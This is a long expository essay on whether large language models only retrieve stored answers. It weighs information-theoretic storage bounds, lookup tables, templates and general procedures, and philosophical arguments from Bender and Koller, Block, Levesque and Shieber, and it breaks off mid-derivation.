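# Memory capacity limits and the claim that language models only retrieve stored answers

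## The retrieval explanation and the argument from size

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. One explanation of how it answers questions is retrieval, which holds that the model stored text during training and reproduces that text, whole or in pieces. A common reply is that a model can store only so much information, so if it correctly answers more different questions than it could store answers to, it cannot be looking every answer up. How much this argument shows depends on what exactly the model is supposed to have stored.

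### Tokens, parameters and bits

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words or parts of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In training, the model receives a stretch of text from a huge collection and gives every possible next token a probability. After "The cat is on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, but the predictions become very good after an enormous number of these adjustments. Developers usually train the model further on human judgments of its answers and then freeze the parameters,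 which hold everything the model retains from training.

We can compare what a model stores with what its answers require by measuring both in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, and picking one of *n* takes log₂ *n*. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses strings of random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power 11, each token carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. The first 63 tokens don't help predict the last one, so there is no pattern a model could use to store the string in fewer bits.

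Ordinary text is partly predictable, so it can be stored in fewer bits. The average information per choice is the entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* runs over the probabilities of the options. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. In English, as Wolfram (2023) points out, a "q" is almost always followed by a "u", so the "u" carries almost no information. A system that has learned such regularities needs to store only the information they don't predict.

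### Memorizing and generalizing

Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference between memorizing an example and generalizing from it with a model asked for 2 to the power 100, which is 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376. The model might produce this answer because the training text contained it. Or it might have learned to multiply during training, in which case it would get the number right even if nobody had ever written it down. The output is the same either way, but the storage differs. Storing the digits takes about 103 bits (31 digits at 3.32 bits each), while a model that can double a number a hundred times needs no extra storage to produce them.

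Morris and colleagues define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular training examples, beyond the information it holds about the process that produced them. They define generalization as the information about that process. Under these definitions, a correct recitation is not by itself evidence of memorization, even when the exact sentence was in the training text.

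### What the critics say

The best-known statements of the retrieval explanation come from linguists and their co-authors. In *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system which sees only the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus, very good at statistics, that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, A and B. It listens until it can predict how B will reply to A, then cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk well. When A describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got "You're not going to get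 away with this!", though current chatbots do much better.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not get by no matter how many messages it overheard. People keep finding new things to say, so it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". People now use the phrase to describe how language models work, but Bender and Koller gave it as a reason to expect a system trained on form alone to fall short. They allowed that memorizing might earn high scores on tests that do not demand perfection. Their argument is already one from size, because it infers that the system will fail from the impossibility of storing so long a list. Their opponents start from a system that succeeds and conclude that it has no such list.

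A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to meaning. Much of their concern was that human readers supply the meaning that fluent text seems to have, and may then trust the text too much.

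The third statement comes with an experiment. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) reports how seven models and 400 people answered 40 short questions. The models got each question three times in each of two formats. A typical item says that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Taken together, the models did no better than chance. The best of them, ChatGPT-4, got 83% right, and the models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that language models predict "fossilized patterns found in training texts" and that their polished output is "patchwork in disguise".

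Wrong answers are weak evidence that models only retrieve stored answers, because a faulty procedure produces errors just as a store with gaps does, and a score doesn't show which of the two caused them. The results are also dated, since the tests took place in December 2023 and February 2024. And one of the stronger phrases attributed to Dentella and colleagues, that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns", comes from a conditional sentence. They wrote that if this is so, the dangers that earlier critics described are to be expected.

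Online, people say more bluntly that a model is "just" searching a look-up table, or "just" stitching together phrases from the internet. The forum post *Against LLM reductionism* recommends restating the claim without such words. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) distinguishes two things that "stitching together" can describe. The first is the task. Every language model combines tokens according to how they occur together in a body of text, since that is what training rewards, so on this reading the phrase is true but trivial. The second is the algorithm, the steps by which the model does the task. On this reading, the phrase means that the model draws its output from a stored table of what it saw in training. This could be false, and it is the only one of the two claims in dispute here.

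People easily slide from one to the other. Millière and Buckner use the name Redescription Fallacy for a closely related error, concluding that a system lacks some ability because a less impressive description of it is also true. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it still produces harmony. Similarly, saying that a model "only predicts the next token" does not explain how the model makes the prediction. They still treat the retrieval explanation as the null hypothesis, which evidence has to rule out first, and they accept that models sometimes repeat long passages of their training text.

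### The argument from size

Ruling it out by asking more questions is harder than it looks. As Yetman notes, a table can reproduce any function with finitely many inputs. For any finite list of questions that a model gets right, there is a possible table that gets them right too. Behavior alone therefore cannot exclude a table of unlimited size. What can exclude it is a limit on the size, and that is where the arithmetic comes in:

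1. A model's storage has a limit.
2. An exact lookup table, a store with a separate entry for every input it answers, needs storage in proportion to the number of its entries.
3. On some tasks, the model correctly answers more distinct inputs than its storage could list.
4. So on those tasks the model is not using an exact lookup table.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The easiest premise to defend is that storage is limited. Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a model can't hold more bits than its number of parameters times the bits for each. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which at 32 bits per parameter takes up 256 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. They also prove that what a model has memorized cannot exceed the information in the model. The practical limit appears to be far lower. In the later version of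 their paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, they estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

They compare those 32 gigabytes with 15 trillion tokens of training text, which they estimate at 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much. That estimate seems low, since it allows under half a byte per token and plain English text takes several, but a higher figure would only widen the gap. The comparison shows that the model cannot hold all of its training text word for word. It doesn't rule out retrieval, because the model could still hold much of the text and answer from that part. The argument from size has to be based on the number of inputs the model gets right, rather than the amount of training text.

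The third premise is therefore the one that needs measurement. It concerns the answered input space, the set of distinct inputs in a defined task that the model answers correctly. The number of possible inputs is easier to calculate, but it can be far larger. The web summary *What Is ChatGPT Doing and Why Does It Work?* repeats well-known figures from Wolfram's essay: 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, while all digitized text comes to a few hundred billion words. A table of how often each triple occurs would therefore be almost entirely empty, but most of those triples are gibberish that nobody will ever type. When the answered input space is too large to check one input at a time, its size has to be estimated by testing a random sample.

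One of the comprehension questions from the experiment above shows how quickly such a set can grow. Alice kissed Jessica and Mary, Samuel kissed Jessica, and Mary kissed Andrew (the original puts all of this in the passive), and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. With 1,000 possible first names for the five people and 100 verbs in place of "kiss", there are about 10¹⁷ different questions of this one form. If a model with 8 billion parameters answered them reliably from an exact lookup table, the table would need about 400,000 times as many bits as the precision ceiling allows, even at one bit per answer and with no space for the questions.

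The conclusion applies task by task. A model has ample room to store the world's 200 or so capital cities, so the argument gives no reason to think it does more than retrieve them. The conclusion also applies only to a model working from its parameters alone. A chatbot that can search the web or run a calculator has storage elsewhere, which the bound on its parameters doesn't cover.

### Templates

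A defender of retrieval can accept all of this with only a small change to the claim. They could say the model stores a template, a pattern with open slots that it fills from the input. One template covers all of those 10¹⁷ questions. It has five slots for names and one for a verb, and the answer is always "yes". If the question were who kissed Mary, the answer would also need a slot for the kisser's name. Apart from the lists of names and verbs, which the model needs for other purposes, the template takes a few dozen words to store. The model still has to recognize that an input fits the pattern and work out which name goes where, but this processing doesn't require a stored entry for each question.

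This is also closer to what the critics wrote. Bender, Gebru and colleagues meant sequences that a model combines, and Dentella and colleagues wrote of patterns. Yetman treats fossilized patterns as another description of a lookup table, which is a stretch, since a pattern can fit many inputs and an entry in an exact table fits one. Of the three statements, only the one about stimulus-response pairs clearly concerns whole inputs, and Bender and Koller mentioned it to say that the job could not be done that way.

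The looser kind of retrieval also has some research support. The University of Oxford news item *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes a *PNAS* study by Oxford and the Allen Institute for AI, which found that language models extend language patterns to new cases by analogy with stored examples rather than by strict grammatical rules. If models work this way, their storage should be compared with the number of stored examples or patterns, which can be many orders of magnitude smaller than the number of questions.

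## Tables, near matches, templates and procedures

Two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it "only retrieves", because the word can describe at least four different processes: exact lookup, near-match retrieval, template filling and running a general procedure. These differ in what the system stores, how much it computes for each question, and how much more it must store to answer more questions. Adding two whole numbers is a good test case because nobody disputes the answers and we can make the numbers as long as we like.

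### Four ways to add

An exact lookup table for addition lists pairs of numbers with their sums, so answering a question only requires finding the right row. There are 10ⁿ whole numbers with up to *n* digits, and therefore 10²ⁿ pairs, so each extra digit makes the table 100 times longer. Ignoring the order of the two numbers saves about half the entries, which makes little difference at this rate of growth. The table also has no answers for pairs it doesn't contain. Yetman gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12.

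Near-match retrieval stores answers for only some inputs, along with a measure of similarity between inputs. For each question, the system returns the answer to the most similar stored input. The store can then be much smaller than the set of questions, but the answers are right only where similar questions have the same answer. Similar addition questions usually have different answers. If the store contains 4,999 + 2,001 = 7,000 and the question is 4,998 + 2,001, the retrieved answer is too large by only one, but all four of its digits are wrong because the correct sum is 6,999. Near matches work well if a rough answer is enough. For two four-digit numbers, 8,100 stored sums, one for each pair of leading two digits, can put every answer within 100 of the correct sum. With extra zeros, the same 8,100 sums give answers within 5% for longer numbers. The size of the store therefore depends on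 how accurate the answers have to be.

A system that uses template filling stores patterns with slots and fills the slots from the input. One template for addition might add a single digit to a number ending in zero by replacing the zero with that digit, so 4,730 + 6 becomes 4,736. This template answers 9,000 sums involving a four-digit number, and ten times as many for each further digit, but it does not work for 4,736 + 6. Covering more kinds of sum takes more templates, so storage grows with the number of kinds rather than the number of individual sums.

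A general procedure is a fixed set of steps whose description does not grow with the number of inputs. For example, a student learning addition memorizes the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and a rule for carrying. To add 4,738 and 2,564, the student starts on the right with 8 + 4 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. In the next column, 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so the student writes 0 and carries 1 again. Two more columns complete the answer, 7,302. The same sums and rule work for numbers of any length, but each extra digit adds a column to compute, and a system using the procedure has to keep track of the column and the carry. This matters for language models because a single pass through the network has a fixed number of steps. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that models that write out intermediate steps can solve step-by-step problems that a single pass cannot.

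The school method of addition uses a lookup table of single-digit sums, and that table could be bigger. If it held the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, the method could add two columns at a time and finish in half the steps. Blocks of *k* digits need 10²ᵏ entries, and when the blocks are as long as the numbers themselves, the method becomes a full lookup table and takes one step. For numbers of a fixed length, methods therefore range gradually from procedure to table. The difference is sharp only when the length can vary, because the full table has to grow as the numbers get longer, while the procedure's table stays the same size.

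### Approximate retrieval

A critic who grants that models answer questions absent from their training text can still argue that the models retrieve near matches. Yetman discusses two versions of this argument. Walid Saba compared language models to fuzzy hash tables, and Subbarao Kambhampati described what they do as approximate retrieval. An ordinary hash table uses a formula to turn each input into an address, so that a program can go straight to the right entry instead of searching for it. A fuzzy one gives similar inputs the same address, or "bucket", so they share an answer.

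Yetman illustrates the idea with a program that translates English words into French. An exact table with entries for "cat" (*chat*) and "kitten" (*chaton*) has no translation for "kitty". The fuzzy version sorts words into buckets by their pairs of adjacent letters. One bucket has the pairs from "cat" and leads to *chat*, and another has the pairs from "kitten" and leads to *chaton*. Three of the four pairs in "kitty" (ki, it and tt) also occur in "kitten", so the program answers *chaton*, which is right. It would give the same answer for "kitchen", which shares ki, it and en with "kitten".

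Yetman replies that a model working as a fuzzy table would still use representations, which are internal states that carry information about a feature and help produce behavior related to it. The table's buckets represent features of the input, in this case pairs of letters. A system that judged grammar could likewise sort sentences by their resemblance to stored patterns of syntax.

That reply supports Yetman's claim that models have representations, but it doesn't settle whether they retrieve stored answers. A fuzzy table can represent letter pairs while retrieving *chaton* from storage, and it still needs a bucket for every French word it can produce.

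How much the stored answers contribute depends on how much computation the sorting requires. Suppose we sort pairs of numbers into buckets by their sum. Two numbers of up to four digits have a sum from 0 to 19,998, so 19,999 buckets would cover every pair.

| Length of each number | Entries in an exact table | Buckets, one per sum | Entries in the school method |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 digits | 10,000 | 199 | 100 |
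| up to 4 digits | 100 million | 19,999 | 100 |
| up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | about 20 billion | 100 |

To put 4,738 + 2,564 in the bucket for 7,302, the system has to add the numbers first, so the buckets save storage only by doing all the arithmetic during sorting. In the translation example, the system compares letters, which is easy but can't produce *chaton* unless that word is in the store. Both systems can be described as "approximate retrieval", but only the translator gets anything from its store that the sorting hasn't already worked out.

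One experiment that Yetman cites tests whether models can do more than return what they stored about similar inputs. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a GPT model sixty numerical color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the codes at random. They then rotated the color space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colors stayed the same. A model that relied on the codes and names it had seen in training should have done worse, but this one scored 36%. This is modest evidence, because the model still missed about two thirds of the colors. However, the scoring was strict, and counted "wine" as wrong where the answer was "dark red".

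Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version of the sceptic's position, that models interpolate between memorized examples. On this view, models succeed on inputs similar enough to their training data and are unreliable elsewhere. The main evidence is that small changes to a task can make a model fail. Models that solve advanced competition mathematics can still get variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers wrong. For example, if the metal weighed two kilograms, the familiar answer that they weigh the same would be incorrect.

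Interpolation can do much more than copy the answer of the nearest stored example, though. A system that has stored 4,738 + 2,563 = 7,301 and 4,738 + 2,565 = 7,303 can average the two answers to get 7,302, the correct answer to 4,738 + 2,564. Addition is so regular that three well-chosen sums determine all the others, if the system can continue a straight line. Such a system would be applying a general procedure to three memorized examples, so the fact that a system "interpolates between memorized examples" does not by itself show that its performance depends mostly on what it has stored.

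Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, concluded, with some qualifications, that language models are more than approximate lookup tables. They accepted that any particular behavior could be approximate retrieval, given how much models can memorize. But they argued that retrieval can't explain every behavior, because researchers who altered models' internal states had found that some answers depend on representations of the task. They also thought that models generalized less well than people, with at best "islands of strongly systematic behavior". Much of the evidence came from small models trained on toy tasks, and they called their own middle position speculative.

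Kambhampati has since extended his doubts to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Millière and Buckner, work by Kambhampati, Stechly, Valmeekam and others found that whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. So a model that writes out a carry may not be using it. This is a good reason not to treat written steps as proof that the model followed a procedure, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

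### Compression

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang also compared a language model to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. The JPEG format saves space by throwing away detail from an image, and software later fills the gaps with something plausible. In Yetman's account of the argument, compression explains why a model can't be searched for exact quotations and why its output looks new, but it doesn't give the model any real capacity to reason. The claim about quotations is too strong, since models do reproduce some of their training text word for word.

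The comparison is imprecise because compression can mean almost anything from blurring to finding the rule. Millière and Buckner give the example of the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Storing it as the prime numbers in a certain range is more efficient than remembering each number, and anyone who stores it that way can also continue it. Similarly, the shortest file from which a computer could rebuild all 100 million sums of two numbers of up to four digits would be little more than a program that adds. Using a shorter code for each row in a table of sums also saves space, but the table still has one row per sum, so the file grows with the number of sums.

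Yetman's reply to Chiang relies on the known result that the best possible predictor of some data is also the best possible compressor of it. Since training rewards a model for predicting well, it also rewards short descriptions of the text, and Yetman suggests that this is how models come to form representations. The result is about ideal predictors, so it doesn't show how far any actual model has moved from storing approximate answers to using rules. A model's errors can give some evidence of this. A blurred table of sums would tend to get the first digits right and the last ones wrong, while someone who adds by the usual procedure but forgets to carry makes mistakes in the columns that should have received the carry, wherever those are.

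### Stored programs

A store might also contain small reusable programs, a view associated with the AI researcher François Chollet. The school method of addition could be one of these programs. To answer a sum, the model would retrieve the program but compute the answer by running it, so it would not need a stored entry for that particular sum. A storage limit counts little against this view, because one short program can answer an unlimited number of questions.

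On this view, the main question is how a system performs when none of its stored programs fits. Chollet's 2019 scheme, which Millière and Buckner summarize, classifies generalization by how unfamiliar the tasks are. In local generalization, a system handles new data on a known range of tasks. In broad generalization, it handles a wide range of tasks with modest changes in the data. In extreme generalization, it handles entirely new tasks, far from anything in training. If a system already has a program for addition, adding two numbers that nobody has added before is local generalization, however long the numbers are. In early 2024 Millière and Buckner credited models with local and perhaps broad generalization, but today's models are far more capable than the ones they judged.

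Tests with artificial languages come closer to separating templates from procedures. In some tests, a model has to use a familiar word in a familiar sentence structure where it has not seen that word before. Filling a template would be enough to pass, and Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do so almost perfectly. Other tests require a structure that never occurred in training, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cat on the mat in the hall by the door". A procedure that can repeat the same step could produce this chain, but a stored template for two phrases has no slot for a third. The transformers failed these tests almost completely.

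Later work suggested that the design of the tests partly explained this apparent evidence for templates. The training examples contained accidental patterns, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, which the models had learned. When researchers rewrote the examples to remove these patterns without changing their meaning, standard transformers improved significantly.

### Growing storage as a mark of retrieval

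Some programs are partly a table and partly a procedure. For example, a program can square the last digit of any whole number, so that 7 and 4,317 both give 49. It computes the remainder after dividing the number by 10, then looks up that remainder in a table of ten squares. The lookup is retrieval, and every answer the program can give is stored in the table. But because the program computes the remainder first, ten entries are enough to handle every whole number.

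If growing storage is the mark of retrieval, this program as a whole is not a lookup table, because 4,317 shares its entry with every other number ending in 7. Any table could go back to its first row whenever it runs out of rows, but almost all of the extra answers would be wrong. They are right here because the function repeats every ten numbers, and the first step uses that fact. It seems fair to say that the program computes part of the function and looks up the rest.

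To rule out the possibility that the final answer came from a store, we would have to count distinct answers instead of distinct questions. That count can't rule out retrieval for the last-digit program, which has only ten possible answers, or for yes-or-no questions like the one about whether anyone kissed Mary, which have only two. Addition is a better test. Two numbers of up to four digits have 19,999 possible sums, but the school method's table only goes up to 18, so the method has to build an answer like 7,302 one digit at a time. A defender of retrieval can still say that the method retrieved the pieces, but that is true of anyone who writes numbers using the digits 0 to 9.

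Checking whether a network must grow to handle more inputs also helps with a more general worry, that any network can be described as a table. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that for a finite set of inputs, we can list the outputs of each neuron, one of the network's small computing units. A neuron might output 3 for the basketball player LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The output of the whole network is then a sum of such lists. This works even for a network that detects edges well in new photographs. But the rows exist only in our description. If we add a thousand photographs, the description gets a thousand rows longer and the network stays the same size.

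Some tasks can only be done by storing more answers, so we learn little about a system from the growth of its storage on them. You can't infer which team Donovan Mitchell plays for from knowing which team LeBron James plays for. Google DeepMind's researchers call this pure memorization, and any system that does it, including a person, has to store more for every athlete. Other tasks combine a rule with exceptions. Most English nouns add "s" in the plural, but "child" needs its own entry, so storage grows with the number of exceptions. A model therefore shouldn't be criticized for retrieving the names of capitals or the plural of "child". The criticism is stronger if the model stores separate answers where a short rule would have worked.

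A small store doesn't guarantee good methods either. Yetman cites work on BERT, an earlier language model, which judged whether one sentence implies another partly by checking whether the first contains all the words of the second. By that rule, "The dog chased the cat" implies "The cat chased the dog". The rule is short and applies to any number of sentences, so it counts as a general procedure, but it is a bad one. A critic who objects to shallow shortcuts, rather than to stored answers, can therefore accept the argument from size and still object.

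Millière and Buckner use a different criterion, which they take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A computation is content-specific if it depends on the particular things it is about, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". It is non-content-specific if the same steps apply whatever the content, as in the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". In the school method, the entry 8 + 4 = 12 is content-specific and the carrying rule isn't. This criterion is based on the form of the computation rather than the size of the store, but the two often lead to the same classification.

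The induction head, a mechanism that Millière and Buckner describe, is for instance a general procedure by either mark. It searches the prompt for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. It looks up the answer in the prompt, and it works on strings that never occurred in training.

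Defenders of approximate retrieval could accept all these distinctions and reply that they are claiming models depend on familiar examples, which can be tested by measuring how fast accuracy falls as questions get less familiar. This is a reasonable position, but it is a prediction about where models fail, and counting bits can't confirm or refute it. Millière and Buckner would object to the label for a different reason. They agree that models blend patterns from their training data, but they point out that many empiricist philosophers thought flexible copying of abstract patterns could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity. On that view, critics can still call template filling retrieval, but doing so doesn't show that models lack anything.

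The same model can also do several of these things at once. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that stored knowledge overrides it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that models run quite different mechanisms in parallel. So whether a model retrieves or computes may depend on the task, and sometimes on the step.

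## How many bits a lookup table needs

Philosophers argued about enormous lookup tables long before anyone compared language models to them. The table was meant as a counterexample to the claim that a machine that behaves intelligently must be intelligent.

### A reply to every conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the best-known lookup-table machine. It is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a huge team of programmers could write down all the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this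 after each of the judge's sentences, matching the whole conversation so far. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

He also estimates how large the list would be. He starts from an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say is smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

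Block's argument doesn't require that anyone could build this machine. He is attacking some behaviorists' definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He suggests that the tapes might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible, and that a few tricks could reduce the memory needed to imitate an ordinary, easily bored person. But he accepts that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

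The claim that language models only retrieve stored answers is about how existing machines work, so a table that could not exist can't support it. Block's machine still illustrates the earlier point that good answers alone can't rule out a table of unlimited size.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is obviously stupid. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic process could turn it into a table with exactly the same behavior, without a team of writers. He argues that we would then have no good reason to credit the model with thoughts and deny them to the table. The table would still be as big as one written by hand, and it would also need to store response delays, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

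### A book of sums

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) challenges the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Levesque uses addition instead of conversation because it is hard to say what counts as a correct reply in conversation. In his version, someone who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up the total in a book. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. The book therefore has (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries.

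Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ totals. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would raise that to 10¹²⁰ totals each. Ignoring the order of the twenty numbers would shrink the book by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸, but more than 10¹⁸¹ entries would remain. If the book had only 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

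However, a pamphlet is enough if it explains a version of the school method. Levesque says that a person who memorizes it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He argues from the size of the big book that any physically possible method of producing these totals amounts to addition. Because the answers can't be looked up, he says, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine partial results.

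This is convincing for sums, partly because he counts any method as addition if it works for lists of any length. He then argues that conversation in Chinese must be even harder to fake, because it is more complex than adding twenty numbers. That is less convincing, because a conversation often allows many acceptable replies, including vague ones. Block describes a program from the 1960s, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It rarely fooled people who were trying to expose it, but it could respond to any number of sentences about fathers with almost no storage.

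### Seconds of conversation

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation if it were as large as physics allows. He imagined one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ meters wide throughout the observable universe, or about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of likely conversations doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in under a minute, there are more likely conversations than bits. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would last only about four minutes.

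Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. If a machine stores *S* bits and speech carries β bits per second, the longest test it can pass is

*t* = log₂ *S* / β.

At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7, so each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds to the original 36.6. Even at the speed of light, replies from the distant parts of such a machine would arrive too late, which cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A stricter physical limit on storage, which depends on a region's surface area rather than its volume, cuts it to 18 seconds. With a trillion bits in every cubic centimeter, a machine with a radius of one mile would reach its limit at 5.6 seconds.

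Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the one-mile machine better than the theoretical maximum. The limits are a little strict for a conversation in which both sides talk. McDermott points out that the key doesn't have to include the machine's own lines, because the judge's lines determine them. If the judge does half the talking, the same storage could cover a conversation about twice as long, which is still around a minute at most.

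Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is conceivable, but he rejects the idea of fitting the tapes into infinitely divisible matter, since the surface-area limit applies however finely matter divides. He mainly argues that a machine no one could build gives us no reason to distrust a test that real machines take. In 2007 he added that defeating Block's objection doesn't prove that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

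His argument must also show that the machine can handle conversations the judge didn't try, a step that matters for language models too. A machine could easily store replies to the few conversations a judge tries, and it needs the enormous table only if it can handle the others as well. If the judge chooses conversations at random, success on the sample is evidence about the rest. For example, Shieber calculates that a machine able to pass fewer than half of all possible tests would pass at least 75 of 100 random tests less than once in 500 attempts.

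### The cost of an entry

A table with 10²⁰⁰ entries is too large to store however few bits each entry takes, so none of these arguments needed an exact entry size. The size matters more for a language model with hundreds of billions of bits, because the comparison is closer.

Suppose a table contains *m* entries, counting each input and each answer as one entry, and entry *i* occurs *nᵢ* times. A program can save space by giving the most common entries the shortest codes. But if the code for "yes" is 0, every other code has to start with 1, or the program couldn't determine where each entry ends. A code of length *l* takes up a share 2⁻ˡ of all possible strings of bits, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. This limit, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, holds for every code that a program can decode unambiguously.

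We want code lengths *lᵢ* that make the total, Σ *nᵢlᵢ*, as small as possible. The minimum comes when each entry's share of the strings is proportional to how often it occurs. Since the shares add up to 1 and the occurrences add up to *m*, the share must be *nᵢ*/*m*, which means a code of log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) bits. The smallest possible table therefore takes

*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) = *mH* bits,

where *H* is the entropy of the entries. For example, suppose that eight entries consist of four "yes", two "no", one "maybe" and one "never". The best codes have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The total is 14 bits, or eight times an entropy of 1.75, compared with 16 bits if every code had the same length.

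Suppose a program of one million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs in our test are different, a table with *m* entries needs *m* log₂ *m* bits. This passes one million when *m* is about 63,000, which is 31,500 inputs and their outputs. So if the program gets 31,500 different inputs right, we can rule out a table of this kind. We could rule it out sooner in practice, because the program also needs space for instructions to search the table and turn the codes back into strings. This wouldn't show that the program always adds a thousand zeros, because it might do something else with strings we didn't try.

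### The best case for a table

This bound assumes that the table stores its inputs, but a better-designed table might not have to. If the questions are numbered, a program can go straight to the 500th answer without storing the number 500 beside it. A similar method works for questions in ordinary English. The program uses a formula to turn each question into three positions in a list, then combines the entries at those positions to get the answer. The table's builder chooses the entries so that every intended question gets the right answer. The list needs only about a tenth more space than the answers themselves.

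This table can't detect when it has no stored answer to a question. Such a question also leads to three positions, so the table returns an arbitrary answer. This drawback is acceptable here because language models can also give wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, and the argument from size counts only the questions they get right.

To find the minimum for any such scheme, suppose there are *N* questions, each with *V* possible answers, and that the answers are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. There are *V*ᴺ ways to assign answers to the questions. A store of *B* bits has 2ᴮ possible states, and each state gives one set of answers. If the store has to be able to hold any assignment, 2ᴮ must be at least *V*ᴺ, so

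*B* ≥ *N* log₂ *V*.

A yes-or-no question needs at least one bit, and a question with 1,000 possible answers needs about ten. Nearly all possible assignments of answers to questions require about this much storage, because a store that is 20 bits too small can hold fewer than one in a million of them.

Models also make mistakes, and a table that may make mistakes can be smaller. Let *e* be the fraction of answers that may be wrong. Each state of the store is then good enough for every assignment that differs from it on at most *eN* questions. There are many ways to choose which questions those are, and *V* − 1 wrong answers to each. As long as *e* is no higher than the error rate of random guessing, the number of assignments that one state can cover is at most

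2^(*N*[*h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*V* − 1)]),

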